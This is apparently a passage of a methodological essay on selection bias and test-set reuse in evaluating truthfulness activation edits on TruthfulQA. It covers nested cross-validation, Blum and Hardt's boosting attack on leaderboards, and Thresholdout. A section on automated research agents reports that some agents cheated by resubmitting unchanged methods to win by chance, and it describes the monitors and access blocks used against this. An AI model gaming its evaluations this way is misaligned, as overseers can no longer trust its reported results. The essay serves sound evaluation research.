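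Two random sets of 48 heads out of 1,024 would share about two heads, so an overlap of 30 between two folds shows strong agreement. Low overlap is not necessarily a problem. Wang and Veitch edited 16 heads of Alpaca-7B and found that optimised edits to random heads often worked as well as optimised edits to the heads with the best probes. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these edits worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights throughout the model, although none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. With ITI's simpler edits, however, the heads with the best probes clearly outperformed random ones, so a ranking that changes completely from fold to fold could still lower an ITI score.

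Differences between the scores of the five outer folds are hard to interpret because chance alone can make them large. At 35% accuracy, the score on a fold of 163 questions has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the best and worst of five folds would differ by almost nine points on average through chance. Releasing the edit from the best fold and quoting its score would reintroduce selection bias. So would rerunning the outer folds with the average of the five chosen strengths, because every test fold helped determine that average.

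**Releasing a final edit.** Tsamardinos and colleagues recommend releasing none of the cross-validated models. The developer instead runs the same procedure once more on all 817 questions, choosing a setting by five-fold cross-validation, then ranking the heads and computing the directions from the whole benchmark. This takes another 24,510 answers. Reusing the setting that most outer folds chose would avoid the extra answers, but the released edit would then come from a slightly different procedure from the one the developer tested. Either way, the nested score is the one to publish, along with the five outer edits and their question lists.

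### How uncertain the score is

The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.7 points for 817 questions at 35% accuracy, but it assumes that the marks are independent, which they are not in cross-validation. Questions in the same outer fold are tested with the same edit, so an unlucky choice of heads affects all of them. The edits in different folds are also related, because any two of the five development sets share three-quarters of their questions, and the test questions of one fold are among those used to fit the edits for the others.

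Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out how these links affect the variance. For $n$ questions in folds of size $m$, the variance of the cross-validated score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one question's mark, $\omega$ is the covariance between two marks in the same fold, and $\gamma$ is the covariance between two marks in different folds. The usual formula includes only the first term.

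Even tiny correlations matter because there are so many pairs of questions. Suppose, for illustration, that the marks on two questions have a correlation of 0.002 if the questions are in the same fold and 0.001 if they are in different folds. With 817 questions in five folds, the variance is almost twice what the usual formula gives, and the standard error rises from 1.7 to about 2.3 points.

One run of cross-validation can't supply the missing terms. It gives three kinds of averages: squared marks, products of two marks from the same fold, and products of two marks from different folds. If $\mu$ is the expected score, these have expected values $\sigma^2+\mu^2$, $\omega+\mu^2$ and $\gamma+\mu^2$. To match the variance formula, an estimator has to weight them by $1/n$, $(m-1)/n$ and $(n-m)/n$. These weights add up to 1 rather than 0, so the result contains an unwanted $\mu^2$. Bengio and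 Grandvalet conclude that no estimator of the variance is unbiased for every distribution of the data.

Repeating cross-validation with new random folds shows how much the score depends on the particular split, which is worth reporting separately. It does not solve the problem, because every repeat uses the same questions. The theorem also applies to the difference between two cross-validated methods, so a paired comparison has the same problem.

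The error can be large. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 examples and 1,000 features, and intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. They should be more reliable for a benchmark of 817 questions and an edit based on averages, since Bates and colleagues expect the usual intervals to improve with more data per feature and a more constrained fit. Still, 1.7 points is best treated as a minimum.

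Bates and colleagues offer a remedy, also called nested cross-validation, that does not choose settings. It repeatedly holds out one fold, runs cross-validation on the rest, and compares its estimate with the average error on the held-out fold. The squared difference combines the error of the estimate with the sampling noise of the held-out fold. The noise is easy to estimate, and subtracting it and averaging over many splits gives the mean squared error of cross-validation. In their simulations, the resulting intervals came much closer to the intended coverage.

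The method needs about 1,000 times as many fits as ordinary cross-validation. With the 200 random splits into ten folds that they used, testing an edit at one fixed setting would require generating about 1.6 million TruthfulQA answers, and tuning inside every split would multiply that number further. The method is more realistic for multiple-choice scores. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) speeds up the calculation for one family of regression models, but faster regression fits don't help when most of the computing time goes to generating text.

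Comparisons between neighbouring settings are especially easy to get wrong. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2025) examines the lasso, a regression method that sets some coefficients to zero. Cross-validation gave accurate intervals for a single lasso fit, but its intervals for the difference between two fits with slightly different penalties missed the true value far too often. More data does not fix the problem, because the two fits become so similar that the real variation in their difference shrinks faster than the instability from fitting. The result is about regression, but it is a good reason not to claim that an edit strength of 16 beats 15 just because a cross-validated interval excludes zero. The problem should be less of a concern when comparing an edited model with an unedited one, because the difference is usually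 much larger and the unedited model involves no fitting.

### Alternatives to nesting

A developer who needs a score for one particular edit can use a single three-way split. *SALT* (Batra, Tillman and colleagues, 2025) did this for an edit that reduces how often a model reveals private data in its reasoning. It used 15% of the dataset to compute the steering direction, 15% to choose the strength, and the remaining 70% (2,912 samples) only for testing. On QwQ-32B, the share of reasoning traces that revealed private data fell from 72.7% to 59.5%.

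On TruthfulQA, the same proportions would give about 123 questions for fitting, 123 for tuning and 571 for testing. Trying 30 settings would take only about 3,700 answers. At 35% accuracy, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.0 points for the test score, not much more than the 1.7 points for all 817 questions. The formula is valid here because only one edit is scored on the test questions.

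The weak point of this split is tuning on 123 questions, which gives each setting's score a standard error of 4.3 points. The developer can improve on this by pooling the 246 development questions and choosing the setting by cross-validation, which takes about 7,400 answers. The split suits edits that need little data, such as ITI, and is the natural choice when the developer wants to release exactly the edit that was tested. If the developer later refits on all 817 questions, the score again measures the procedure rather than the released edit. Bates and colleagues found that refitting makes the intervals slightly too narrow, but not enough to be a major worry.

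Bootstrap bias correction, which Tsamardinos and colleagues introduced, is useful when you have already run a non-nested sweep. It starts from a table with one row per question and one column per setting. Each score in the table comes from an edit fitted without that row's question.

1. Draw 817 rows at random with replacement. Some rows appear more than once, and about 300 do not appear at all.
2. Choose the setting with the best score on the drawn rows.
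3. Score that setting on the rows that were left out.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and average the scores from step 3.

The average estimates how well the winning setting does on questions not used to choose it, and it requires no new answers. If the questions are grouped, the developer should draw whole groups. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes a variant that draws whole folds, but five folds would allow only a few distinct combinations.

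In Tsamardinos and colleagues' simulations, the uncorrected winning score was up to 17 points too high, while nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap correction tended to give scores that were too low, by 1.3 points more than nesting on average and by 3.4 points with only 20 samples. Some underestimation is expected because each draw contains only about 63% of the distinct questions, which makes the choice noisier. On nine real datasets, both methods had low bias, though results varied by dataset. Tsamardinos and colleagues advise against an older shortcut that estimates the bias by comparing the overall winner with the best setting in each fold. With very small folds, this shortcut can turn a 70% error rate into an estimate of 140%.

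For activation edits, the correction has a small gap that nesting avoids. A question left out of a draw may still have helped to fit the edits that answered the drawn questions, and so may have slightly influenced which setting won. This probably matters little for averaged directions and more for trained networks. The correction also covers only the settings in the table. If the developer tried three prompts on the benchmark and kept marks for only one, the bias from that choice remains. An auditor can apply the correction to a published sweep, provided the developer has released the marks for every question under every setting.

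| Method | Answers for tuning, 30 settings | Questions for fitting each tested edit | Questions scored | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way split, 15/15/70 | 3,700 | 123 | 571 | One edit |
| Bootstrap correction, five folds | 24,500 | 654 | 817 | The procedure |
| Nested, two outer folds | 24,500 | 408 | 817 | The procedure |
| Nested, five outer folds | 98,000 | 654 | 817 | The procedure |

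Full nesting with five outer folds is worth using when an edit has many trained parts and needs most of the benchmark to fit them, or when two procedures perform similarly and both need equally careful tuning. For a simple ITI-style edit, two outer folds give nearly the same protection and require a quarter as many answers.

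## Repeated scoring on the same benchmark

Nested cross-validation keeps the test questions out of every choice made within a run, but the developer can still use the result to change the method. Suppose a team runs the whole procedure on TruthfulQA, gets a disappointing score, thinks of a better way to compute the steering direction, and runs everything again on the same 817 questions. In both runs, no test question helps to fit or tune the edit it is used to score. But the team designed the new version in response to the old score, and will keep whichever version did better. Scoring repeatedly on the same test set, with earlier scores shaping later attempts, is called adaptive reuse.

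If the team tries ten equally good versions and publishes the best, its score has the same selection bias as the best of ten settings, roughly 0.8 to 2.6 points at 35% accuracy. A whole field can do this over several years, as each team looks at published methods and their scores, keeps what seemed to work and changes the rest. The methods gradually become fitted to the benchmark, even if nobody tunes on a test fold.

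### How much a series of scores can reveal

Adaptive reuse can cause far more bias than picking the best of several attempts, because a developer can combine information from many scores. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrated this in *The Ladder* with a "boosting attack" on competition leaderboards. If the labels of TruthfulQA's 790 binary-choice pairs were secret, and a server would mark any answer sheet but return only the share of correct answers, someone who knew nothing about the questions could proceed as follows.

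1. Fill in 100 answer sheets at random and submit each one.
2. Reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half.
3. For each pair, choose the answer that most of the 100 sheets now give.

The resulting sheet scores about 61% on these pairs. With $n$ pairs, the score of a random sheet has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 1.8 points. After the reversals, every sheet is at or above half, by an average of

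$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}} \approx 0.014.$$

Each sheet is therefore right on any given pair with probability 51.4%. This is a tiny advantage, but the 100 votes on a pair are independent. On average 51.4 of them are right, with a standard deviation of 5, and for $k$ sheets the majority is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(2\delta\sqrt{k}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}},$$

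where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For $k = 100$ and $n = 790$, this gives 61%. Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them, which would give 58% here.

The sheet would still score 50% on new pairs. On the original pairs, the best of the 100 random sheets would score only about 54.5%. With 1,000 sheets, the best one reaches about 56% and the majority vote 82%, because with $k$ sheets the gain from picking the best grows with $\sqrt{\log k}$ and the gain from combining them grows with $\sqrt{k}$.

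The usual statistical guarantees don't cover the majority sheet, because its contents depend on the other 100 scores. If all 101 answer sheets had been fixed in advance, the chance that any of their scores would be more than about 7 points from its true value would be at most 5%. The majority sheet's score is 11 points off.

Honest development can resemble the attack, though nobody needs the attack to cheat on TruthfulQA, since the answers are public. A developer might test 100 small changes to an edit one at a time, keep those that raise the score, undo or reverse those that lower it, and combine the results. The effects of these changes would not add up as neatly as votes do, so the bias would probably be smaller than in the attack, but it could still be larger than the bias from picking the single best-scoring edit.

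Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, derive an upper limit on this kind of bias. They study in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, and ask what happens when a developer chooses the examples by their score. If the choice carries $\kappa$ units of information about the $k$ scored examples, and each example earns between 0 and 1, the expected error is at most

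$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{2k}}.$$

Each round of choosing one of $M$ fixed prompts adds at most $\ln M$ to $\kappa$. The boosting attack uses the scores only to decide whether to reverse each sheet, so $\kappa$ is at most $100 \ln 2$, or 69. This limits the bias to 21 points, and the actual bias is 11.

The limit is 3.1 points for a developer who chooses once among five prompts using all 817 TruthfulQA questions. Ten successive rounds of five options raise it to 9.9 points. Choosing among 30 prompts on only 40 questions gives a limit of 21 points, because the limit depends on the number of questions scored, not the number available. Scoring the final prompt on fresh questions adds no selection bias. These figures are a rough guide for activation edits, because an edit fitted on other benchmark questions doesn't quite meet the assumptions.

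Li and Long tested the theory on Banking77, a dataset of customer questions to a bank. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, used up to 64 recipes for retrieving examples. The gap between the winning recipe's validation score and its true performance grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M / k}$, and a high-probability version of the limit held in all 24,000 resampled selections. The actual gaps were well below that limit, as expected when many recipes perform similarly.

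### From ITI to QRAE

Using this limit requires knowing how many choices the scores influenced, and published work on activation edits only partly reports this number. The table shows a prominent result for each of five methods. The last, Query-Routed Activation Editing (QRAE) by Liao and colleagues, chooses heads and adjusts the steering direction separately for each question.

| Method | Model | Metric | Unedited | Edited | Gain in points |
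|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, 2023 | Alpaca | True\*Info | 32.5% | 65.1% | 32.6 |
| Truth Forest, 2023 | Llama-2-7B | Truthful answers | 40.8% | 74.5% | 33.7 |
| TruthX, 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | True\*Info | 31.9% | 65.5% | 33.6 |
| REAL, 2026 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | MC1 | 28.5% | 37.0% | 8.5 |
| QRAE, 2026 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | True\*Info | 62.0% | 85.1% | 23.1 |

These gains cannot be ranked because they are measured differently. Truth Forest's headline figure counts truthful answers whether or not they are informative. On True\*Info, which requires both, Chen and colleagues report a smaller gain of 18.5 points for the same model, from 37.5% to 56.0%. REAL's figure is for multiple choice, where gains are often smaller.

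The papers also report different True\*Info scores for the unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat, 58.6% in the Truth Forest paper and 31.9% in the TruthX paper, although both teams used fine-tuned GPT-3 judges. TruthX's edited score of 65.5% is therefore only 7 points above Truth Forest's unedited score.

Results from a single team are easier to compare. Liao and colleagues reran the older methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. True\*Info rose by 7.0 points with ITI, 11.2 with Truth Forest and 2.9 with TruthX, while MC1 rose by 2.0, 2.4 and 3.7 points respectively. TruthX, the newest of the three, had the smallest gain on True\*Info and the largest on MC1. The team's own method, QRAE, gained 23.1 points on True\*Info and 24.2 on MC1, but the team had more reason to tune it well than to tune the baselines.

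When Chen and colleagues ran ITI on LLaMA-7B themselves, True\*Info rose by 12.5 points, close to the 11.8 that Li and colleagues had reported. This rules out a mistake in only one team's code as the source of the gain. But both teams used the same 817 questions, so the agreement can't show whether the method overfits to them.

Old scores also affect later results when papers reuse earlier settings. Truth Forest edits 48 heads, as ITI, REAL and QRAE do. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) ran TruthX's released Llama-2-7B checkpoint on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice task, using the best values from the original TruthX paper. It did not tune TruthX further, but those values already came from TruthfulQA.

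**Nobody can tell whether a published method was scored on TruthfulQA 50 times or 5,000.** The REAL paper prints 60 MC1 scores for one model in the two tables that vary the number of heads and the strength. Zhan and colleagues deserve credit for this, since most such scores stay in a log file or are never recorded. A competition organiser who keeps the labels secret can count submissions, but TruthfulQA's labels have been public for years, so anyone can score a method on their own computer as often as they like.

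### Evidence from image recognition and Kaggle

Researchers have reused other test sets just as freely, and the damage has often been small. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) and ImageNet (10,000 images), two benchmarks that developers had tuned on for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could, then tested old and new models on both the original and the new test sets.

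Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. To find out why, Recht and colleagues divided the difference in error into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are the error rates on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the error rates on unlimited images of each kind. The first bracket is the effect of adapting to the old test set, the second is any difference in difficulty, and the third is sampling error. With 10,000 new images, sampling error is only about one percentage point either way, so the cause had to be adaptation or difficulty.

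The more accurate models tended to lose less accuracy on the new test sets. If adaptation were the main cause of the drop, newer models should have lost more, because their developers had more old scores to learn from. On ImageNet, AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the most accurate model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so the lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 to 28.2 points. Across all models, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the ranking barely changed.

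Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, accuracy returned almost to its original level. A small bias shared equally by all models would shift the whole line without changing its slope, so their slopes cannot rule one out. Such a bias would have little effect on comparisons between models, which is what most researchers used the benchmarks for.

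Machine-learning competitions on Kaggle provide a more direct test, because the organiser scores entries on one part of a hidden test set during the competition and on another part at the end. Roelofs and colleagues examined many of these competitions in 2019. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that they found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though competitors had repeatedly scored their models on the first part.

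Blum and Hardt report results from a competition to predict the quality of photographs. Its 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, which Kaggle scored on 3,600 public test samples and later on 8,400 private ones. The top 50 submissions generally did slightly better on the private samples than on the public ones. With yes-or-no labels, a deliberate boosting attack using the same number of queries and public samples would have raised the public score by about 21 points. The competitors evidently did nothing similar with their feedback.

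### Whether the same reasons hold for TruthfulQA

The clearest difference between ImageNet and the 790 pairs is size. The effect of the boosting attack depends on $k/n$, the ratio of queries to test examples. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, it would take about 6,300 queries to gain as much as 100 queries do on the 790 pairs, even if every image had only two possible labels.

ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, and *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites a theoretical result that having many classes makes it harder to overfit by reusing a test set. An image model has many ways to be wrong, so a change in its score reveals less about the correct label. TruthfulQA has little of this protection, because the binary-choice version has two options and a judge marks each written answer as true or false. But CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and Recht and colleagues found no sign of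 harmful adaptation there either.

Reusing a benchmark can also be harmless when the methods being compared make similar mistakes. The best submissions in the photograph competition failed on roughly the same samples, which limits selection bias, as it does for edits that differ only in strength. Editing methods from different teams probably have fewer mistakes in common.

Blum and Hardt suggest that developers may also protect themselves unintentionally. If they respond only when a new version scores well above the previous best, they ignore most of the small random differences that make the attack work. Gains of 20 or 30 points over an unedited model are easily large enough, but the design decisions behind an edit often rest on much smaller differences. On LLaMA-7B, the full Truth Forest method scored 50.2% True\*Info, compared with 49.7% without its multiple orthogonal directions, a difference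 of about four questions.

ImageNet developers also train their models on separate images, whereas activation edits are fitted on the benchmark itself. The ImageNet results are therefore evidence only about repeatedly choosing between methods, not about leakage through the fitted directions, the chosen heads or a full-data checkpoint.

The reassuring evidence therefore applies only partly here. A team that picks the best of many similar edits could plausibly inflate its score by one or two points. The bias could be several times larger if the team combined dozens of small changes, each chosen by its test score. Adaptive reuse alone is very unlikely to explain ITI's gain of 32.6 points on Alpaca, but it could easily explain a gap of two or three points between recent methods.

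A direct check would copy the ImageNet experiment by writing new questions in the style of TruthfulQA and scoring both the edited and unedited models on them. Suppose an edit raises a model's score from 40% to 60% on the old questions. A rise from 35% to 55% on the new ones would suggest that they are harder but the edit works equally well. A rise from 38% to 48% would suggest that about half of the gain depended on the old questions, through leakage, adaptive reuse or both. The new set could not exactly replicate the original, because Lin and colleagues used GPT-3 to filter many of their questions.

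### Research agents and the number of queries

AI agents can now propose, build and score methods with little human help, so they can make years' worth of queries in a few days. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours, sharing their code and a leaderboard. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so the total was less than $1,000 per problem. The agents mostly used forms of fine-tuning, but for jailbreaks they also edited the direction that makes a model refuse requests.

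The experiment separates the scores that the agents may optimise from those that test the result.

| Measurement | What the agents know | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five scored benchmarks | Names, starting scores and the result of every attempt, but no test questions or answers | Improving the methods |
| One held-out benchmark | Only that it exists | Checking the leading methods and choosing one for further tests |
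| Open-ended audits by another AI model | No results | Final test |

For deception, the agents optimised for scores on three parts of MASK, and the held-out benchmark was DeceptionBench, which gives models different reasons to deceive. In the audits, an AI model invents new scenarios and tries to provoke the behaviour over several turns. The operating system blocks the agents from accessing the held-out data, and a monitor reads each method's code before training to check that it uses no benchmark data.

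The way the scores are combined also makes it harder to benefit from luck on one benchmark. For each benchmark, the evaluator computes

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves, and then takes the geometric mean over the benchmarks. A method that achieves 40%, 40% and 2.5% gets an overall score of 16%, although the ordinary average is 27.5%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero.

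The winning score is still too high. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that it is the best of roughly 150 noisy results and call it "biased upwards". Their benchmarks average about 200 test examples, so at 50% accuracy one score has a standard error of 3.5 points. If 150 methods were equally good, the best score on one such benchmark would be about 9 points too high with independent errors, or 3 points too high if the errors had a correlation of 0.9. Combining several benchmarks should reduce this bias.

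The held-out results are therefore better evidence. For all ten problems, the top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on the held-out benchmark, which had not been used to rank the methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so that benchmark became a validation set for this choice. They used the audits as the final test, and there the chosen methods did better than the original models in almost every comparison.

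In one experiment, agents optimised only one benchmark, and the improvement didn't generalise. The same could happen in work on activation edits, which often uses TruthfulQA as the only benchmark for both development and the headline result.

Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. Of 1,601 methods, monitoring flagged 39 for cheating, and 26 of those cases involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard. An evaluator can prevent this by averaging every method's score over the same fixed seeds and returning the stored result if someone submits the method again.

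An agent developing truthfulness edits can reasonably use TruthfulQA as one of its scored benchmarks, but the held-out test should come from another source. TruthfulQA's questions and answers are widely available online, and the model behind the agent may have seen them in training, so hiding the file from the agent is not enough. The evaluator should also save every score it returns, including those for abandoned methods, so that whoever judges the final edit knows how many attempts preceded it.

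## Hidden test sets that limit what each query reveals

A log of every score records how often a developer consulted a test set, but it doesn't stop those scores from shaping the edit. A stronger defence is to give the questions to a custodian outside the team, who runs each proposed edit on them and returns as little information as possible. If an algorithm controls what the custodian returns, the hidden set is a reusable holdout. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, built one from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a database without exposing any one person in it.

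TruthfulQA is public, so in the examples below the custodian holds 400 new questions in the same style. An ordinary score on these questions has a standard error of 2.4 points at 35% accuracy.

### Differential privacy

Let $A$ be an algorithm that takes a test set $S$ and returns a partly random answer, such as a score plus noise. Let $S'$ be the same test set with one question swapped for another. $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible answers,

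$$P[A(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(S') \in O] + \delta.$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the swap hardly changes how likely any answer is, so an answer contains very little information about any single question.

The simplest way to do this is to add noise to the score. Swapping one of $n$ questions changes an average score by at most $1/n$. If the custodian adds noise from a Laplace distribution (symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero) of scale $\sigma$, the answer is private with $\varepsilon = 1/(n\sigma)$ and $\delta = 0$. With 400 questions and a noise scale of 2.5 points, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

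Privacy limits overfitting because a developer can overfit only by using peculiarities of the particular test questions. Suppose the developer chooses an edit using private answers. Pick one test question and imagine that the custodian had used a different one in its place. The developer would have chosen each possible edit with almost the same probability, and the original question would then have been new to that edit. The edit's expected mark on a test question therefore can't be much higher than its expected mark on a new one. If $p$ is the expected mark on new questions, the definition gives

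$$E[\text{hidden score}] \le e^{\varepsilon}p + \delta.$$

With $p = 0.4$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the hidden score is at most 4.2 points too high on average. This bound holds however the developer uses the answers, including combining them as in the boosting attack, because no calculation on private answers can make them less private.

Privacy also survives repeated queries, but it weakens. If each answer has its own $\varepsilon_i$ and $\delta_i$, and the developer can use earlier answers to choose later queries, the whole series is private with the sums of the $\varepsilon_i$ and the $\delta_i$. For many answers with the same small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, a more careful rule gives a lower total. For any $\delta' > 0$, $m$ answers together have

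$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2m\ln(1/\delta')} + m\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1),$$

at the price of adding $\delta'$ to the total $\delta$. For 100 answers with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta' = 10^{-6}$, simple addition gives 1.0 and the careful rule gives 0.54.

Such small values of $\varepsilon$ require a lot of noise on a small test set. With 400 questions, reaching 0.01 would take noise with a scale of 25 points, which would hide any realistic difference between two edits. With noise of 2.5 points, $\varepsilon$ reaches 1 after ten answers, and the inequality above then allows the hidden score to be 69 points too high.

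### Thresholdout, line by line

*Thresholdout*, the main algorithm of Dwork and colleagues, limits what it reveals about the hidden test set by using the hidden score only when it differs enough from the score the developer already has. The custodian sets a threshold $T$, a noise scale $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. The algorithm then handles each proposed edit as follows:

1. If the budget has run out, return nothing.
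2. Compute the edit's average score on the development questions and on the hidden questions.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two scores.
4. Compare this gap with a noisy threshold, $T + \gamma + \eta$. The noise $\gamma$ has scale $2\sigma$ and stays the same until the next overrun. The noise $\eta$ has scale $4\sigma$ and is new for every edit.
5. If the gap is within the noisy threshold, return the development score unchanged.
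6. If the gap is larger, return the hidden score plus new noise of scale $\sigma$. Reduce the budget by one and draw a new $\gamma$.

Implementing step 6 requires care because the paper describes it in two conflicting ways. In the introduction, the algorithm returns the training-set average plus noise when an edit overfits. In the algorithm figure, the detailed description and the privacy proof, it returns the hidden score plus noise. The figure must be right, because adding noise to the overfitted score would still give the developer the wrong number.

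Dwork and colleagues point out that the development score can be any estimate, so a developer can submit a cross-validated score instead of the score on the questions used to fit the edit. Cross-validation is a better choice for activation edits because a score on the fitting questions would often be too high and would use up the budget quickly. A one-sided version uses the budget only when the development score is too high.

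In Dwork and colleagues' test on artificial data, an analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign, then built a classifier from those with the strongest training correlations. This resembles ranking attention heads by probe accuracy and checking each head on the test questions. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, but the one built from 500 attributes scored over 63% on the ordinary hidden set.

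When the analyst used Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The algorithm therefore blocked false patterns without hiding the real ones. But Dwork and colleagues used weaker settings than their proof requires, and Gaussian instead of Laplace noise, so the proof doesn't cover these results.

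### Five edits and 400 hidden questions

In an invented example, a developer proposes five edits. The custodian uses a threshold of 4 points, a noise scale of 1 point and a budget of two. $\gamma$ starts at +0.8 and changes to −1.3 after the first overrun.

| Edit | Development score | Hidden score | Gap | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0% | 42.5% | 1.5 | 4 + 0.8 − 1.1 = 3.7 | 44.0% | 2 |
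| 2 | 49.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 | 4 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 5.2 | 43.0% + 0.7 = 43.7% | 1 |
| 3 | 46.0% | 44.5% | 1.5 | 4 − 1.3 + 2.2 = 4.9 | 46.0% | 1 |
| 4 | 47.0% | 44.0% | 3.0 | 4 − 1.3 − 0.9 = 1.8 | 44.0% − 1.2 = 42.8% | 0 |
| 5 | 48.0% | 45.5% | – | – | None | 0 |

The developer sees only the answers and would choose edit 3. Its 46.0% is the development score, which Thresholdout has confirmed only to within a few points. The answer for edit 2 is more useful because it corrects a score that was six points too high. Edit 4 used up the budget by bad luck, since its gap was smaller than the nominal threshold, so the developer never learns about edit 5, which has the highest hidden score.

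Thresholdout as a whole is differentially private with $\varepsilon = 2B/(\sigma n)$. Here $\varepsilon = 4/(0.01 \times 400) = 1$, which is too large to protect against deliberate overfitting.

Dwork and colleagues' theorem gives settings that do protect against it. Suppose a developer may submit up to $m$ edits, and the custodian wants every answer to be within $\tau$ of the true score with probability at least $1-\beta$. The custodian sets $T = 3\tau/4$ and $\sigma = \tau/(96\ln(4m/\beta))$. The guarantee holds for each answer as long as fewer than $B$ edits up to that point had a development score more than $\tau/2$ from the truth, provided the hidden set is large enough. With the paper's constants put in, a sufficient size is

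$$n \ge \frac{1536\,B\,\ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}.$$

An alternative condition grows more slowly with $B$, but it helps only for budgets above about 15,000.

For five edits, 95% confidence and a budget of one, 400 questions give

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{1536 \times \ln 400}{400}} \approx 4.8.$$

Scores run from 0 to 1, so this tolerance of 480 percentage points guarantees nothing. The custodian would need about 9,200 hidden questions to reduce $\tau$ to 100 points, which is still useless, and 920,000 to reduce it to 10 points. Even the artificial experiment, with 10,000 hidden examples and 10,000 attributes to check, has no meaningful guarantee.

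The 2.4-point standard error describes the typical error of one score, while the theorem covers the largest error over several adaptive queries, so the two are not directly comparable. For five edits fixed before anyone looks at the hidden set, a standard worst-case bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts all five scores within 8.1 points of their true values with 95% confidence. Thresholdout's tolerance is almost 60 times as wide as that 8.1-point margin.

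The noise has to be small compared with $\tau$ but large compared with $1/n$. In this example, the theorem's $\sigma$ for getting within 10 points is 0.017 points. A single question is worth 0.25 points, so noise that small hides almost nothing about the questions.

Newer theory doesn't solve this for small test sets. Huh (2026) explains in *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* that methods that run in reasonable time generally need the number of samples to grow with the square root of the number of adaptive queries. Huh's method needs only logarithmic growth, but it requires a way to sample from a known distribution that covers the real one well. Even in the favourable case where we know how questions are sampled but not their yes-or-no labels, answering 100 queries to within 5 percentage points (0.1 on Huh's scale from −1 to 1) would take about 138,000 questions,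 ignoring constant factors.

### The Ladder

Developers often want to know only whether a new edit beats the best one so far. Blum and Hardt designed the *Ladder* for this case. It publishes only the best score so far and updates it only when a new submission beats it by more than a fixed step. It rounds each new score to a multiple of the step before publishing it.

Suppose the best published score is 40% and it can rise only in steps of 5 points. Submissions that score 43% and 44% both return 40%, so the developer can't tell which was better. A submission that scores 47% raises the published score to 45%. After the first submission, the score can rise only about 20 times, however many edits the developer tries. Few sequences of answers are therefore possible, and the developer can learn little about the questions from them.

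The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score and not the score of each submission. A smaller step makes the published score more precise but allows more updates, and each update reveals something. With the best compromise, the error after $k$ submissions on $n$ questions is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

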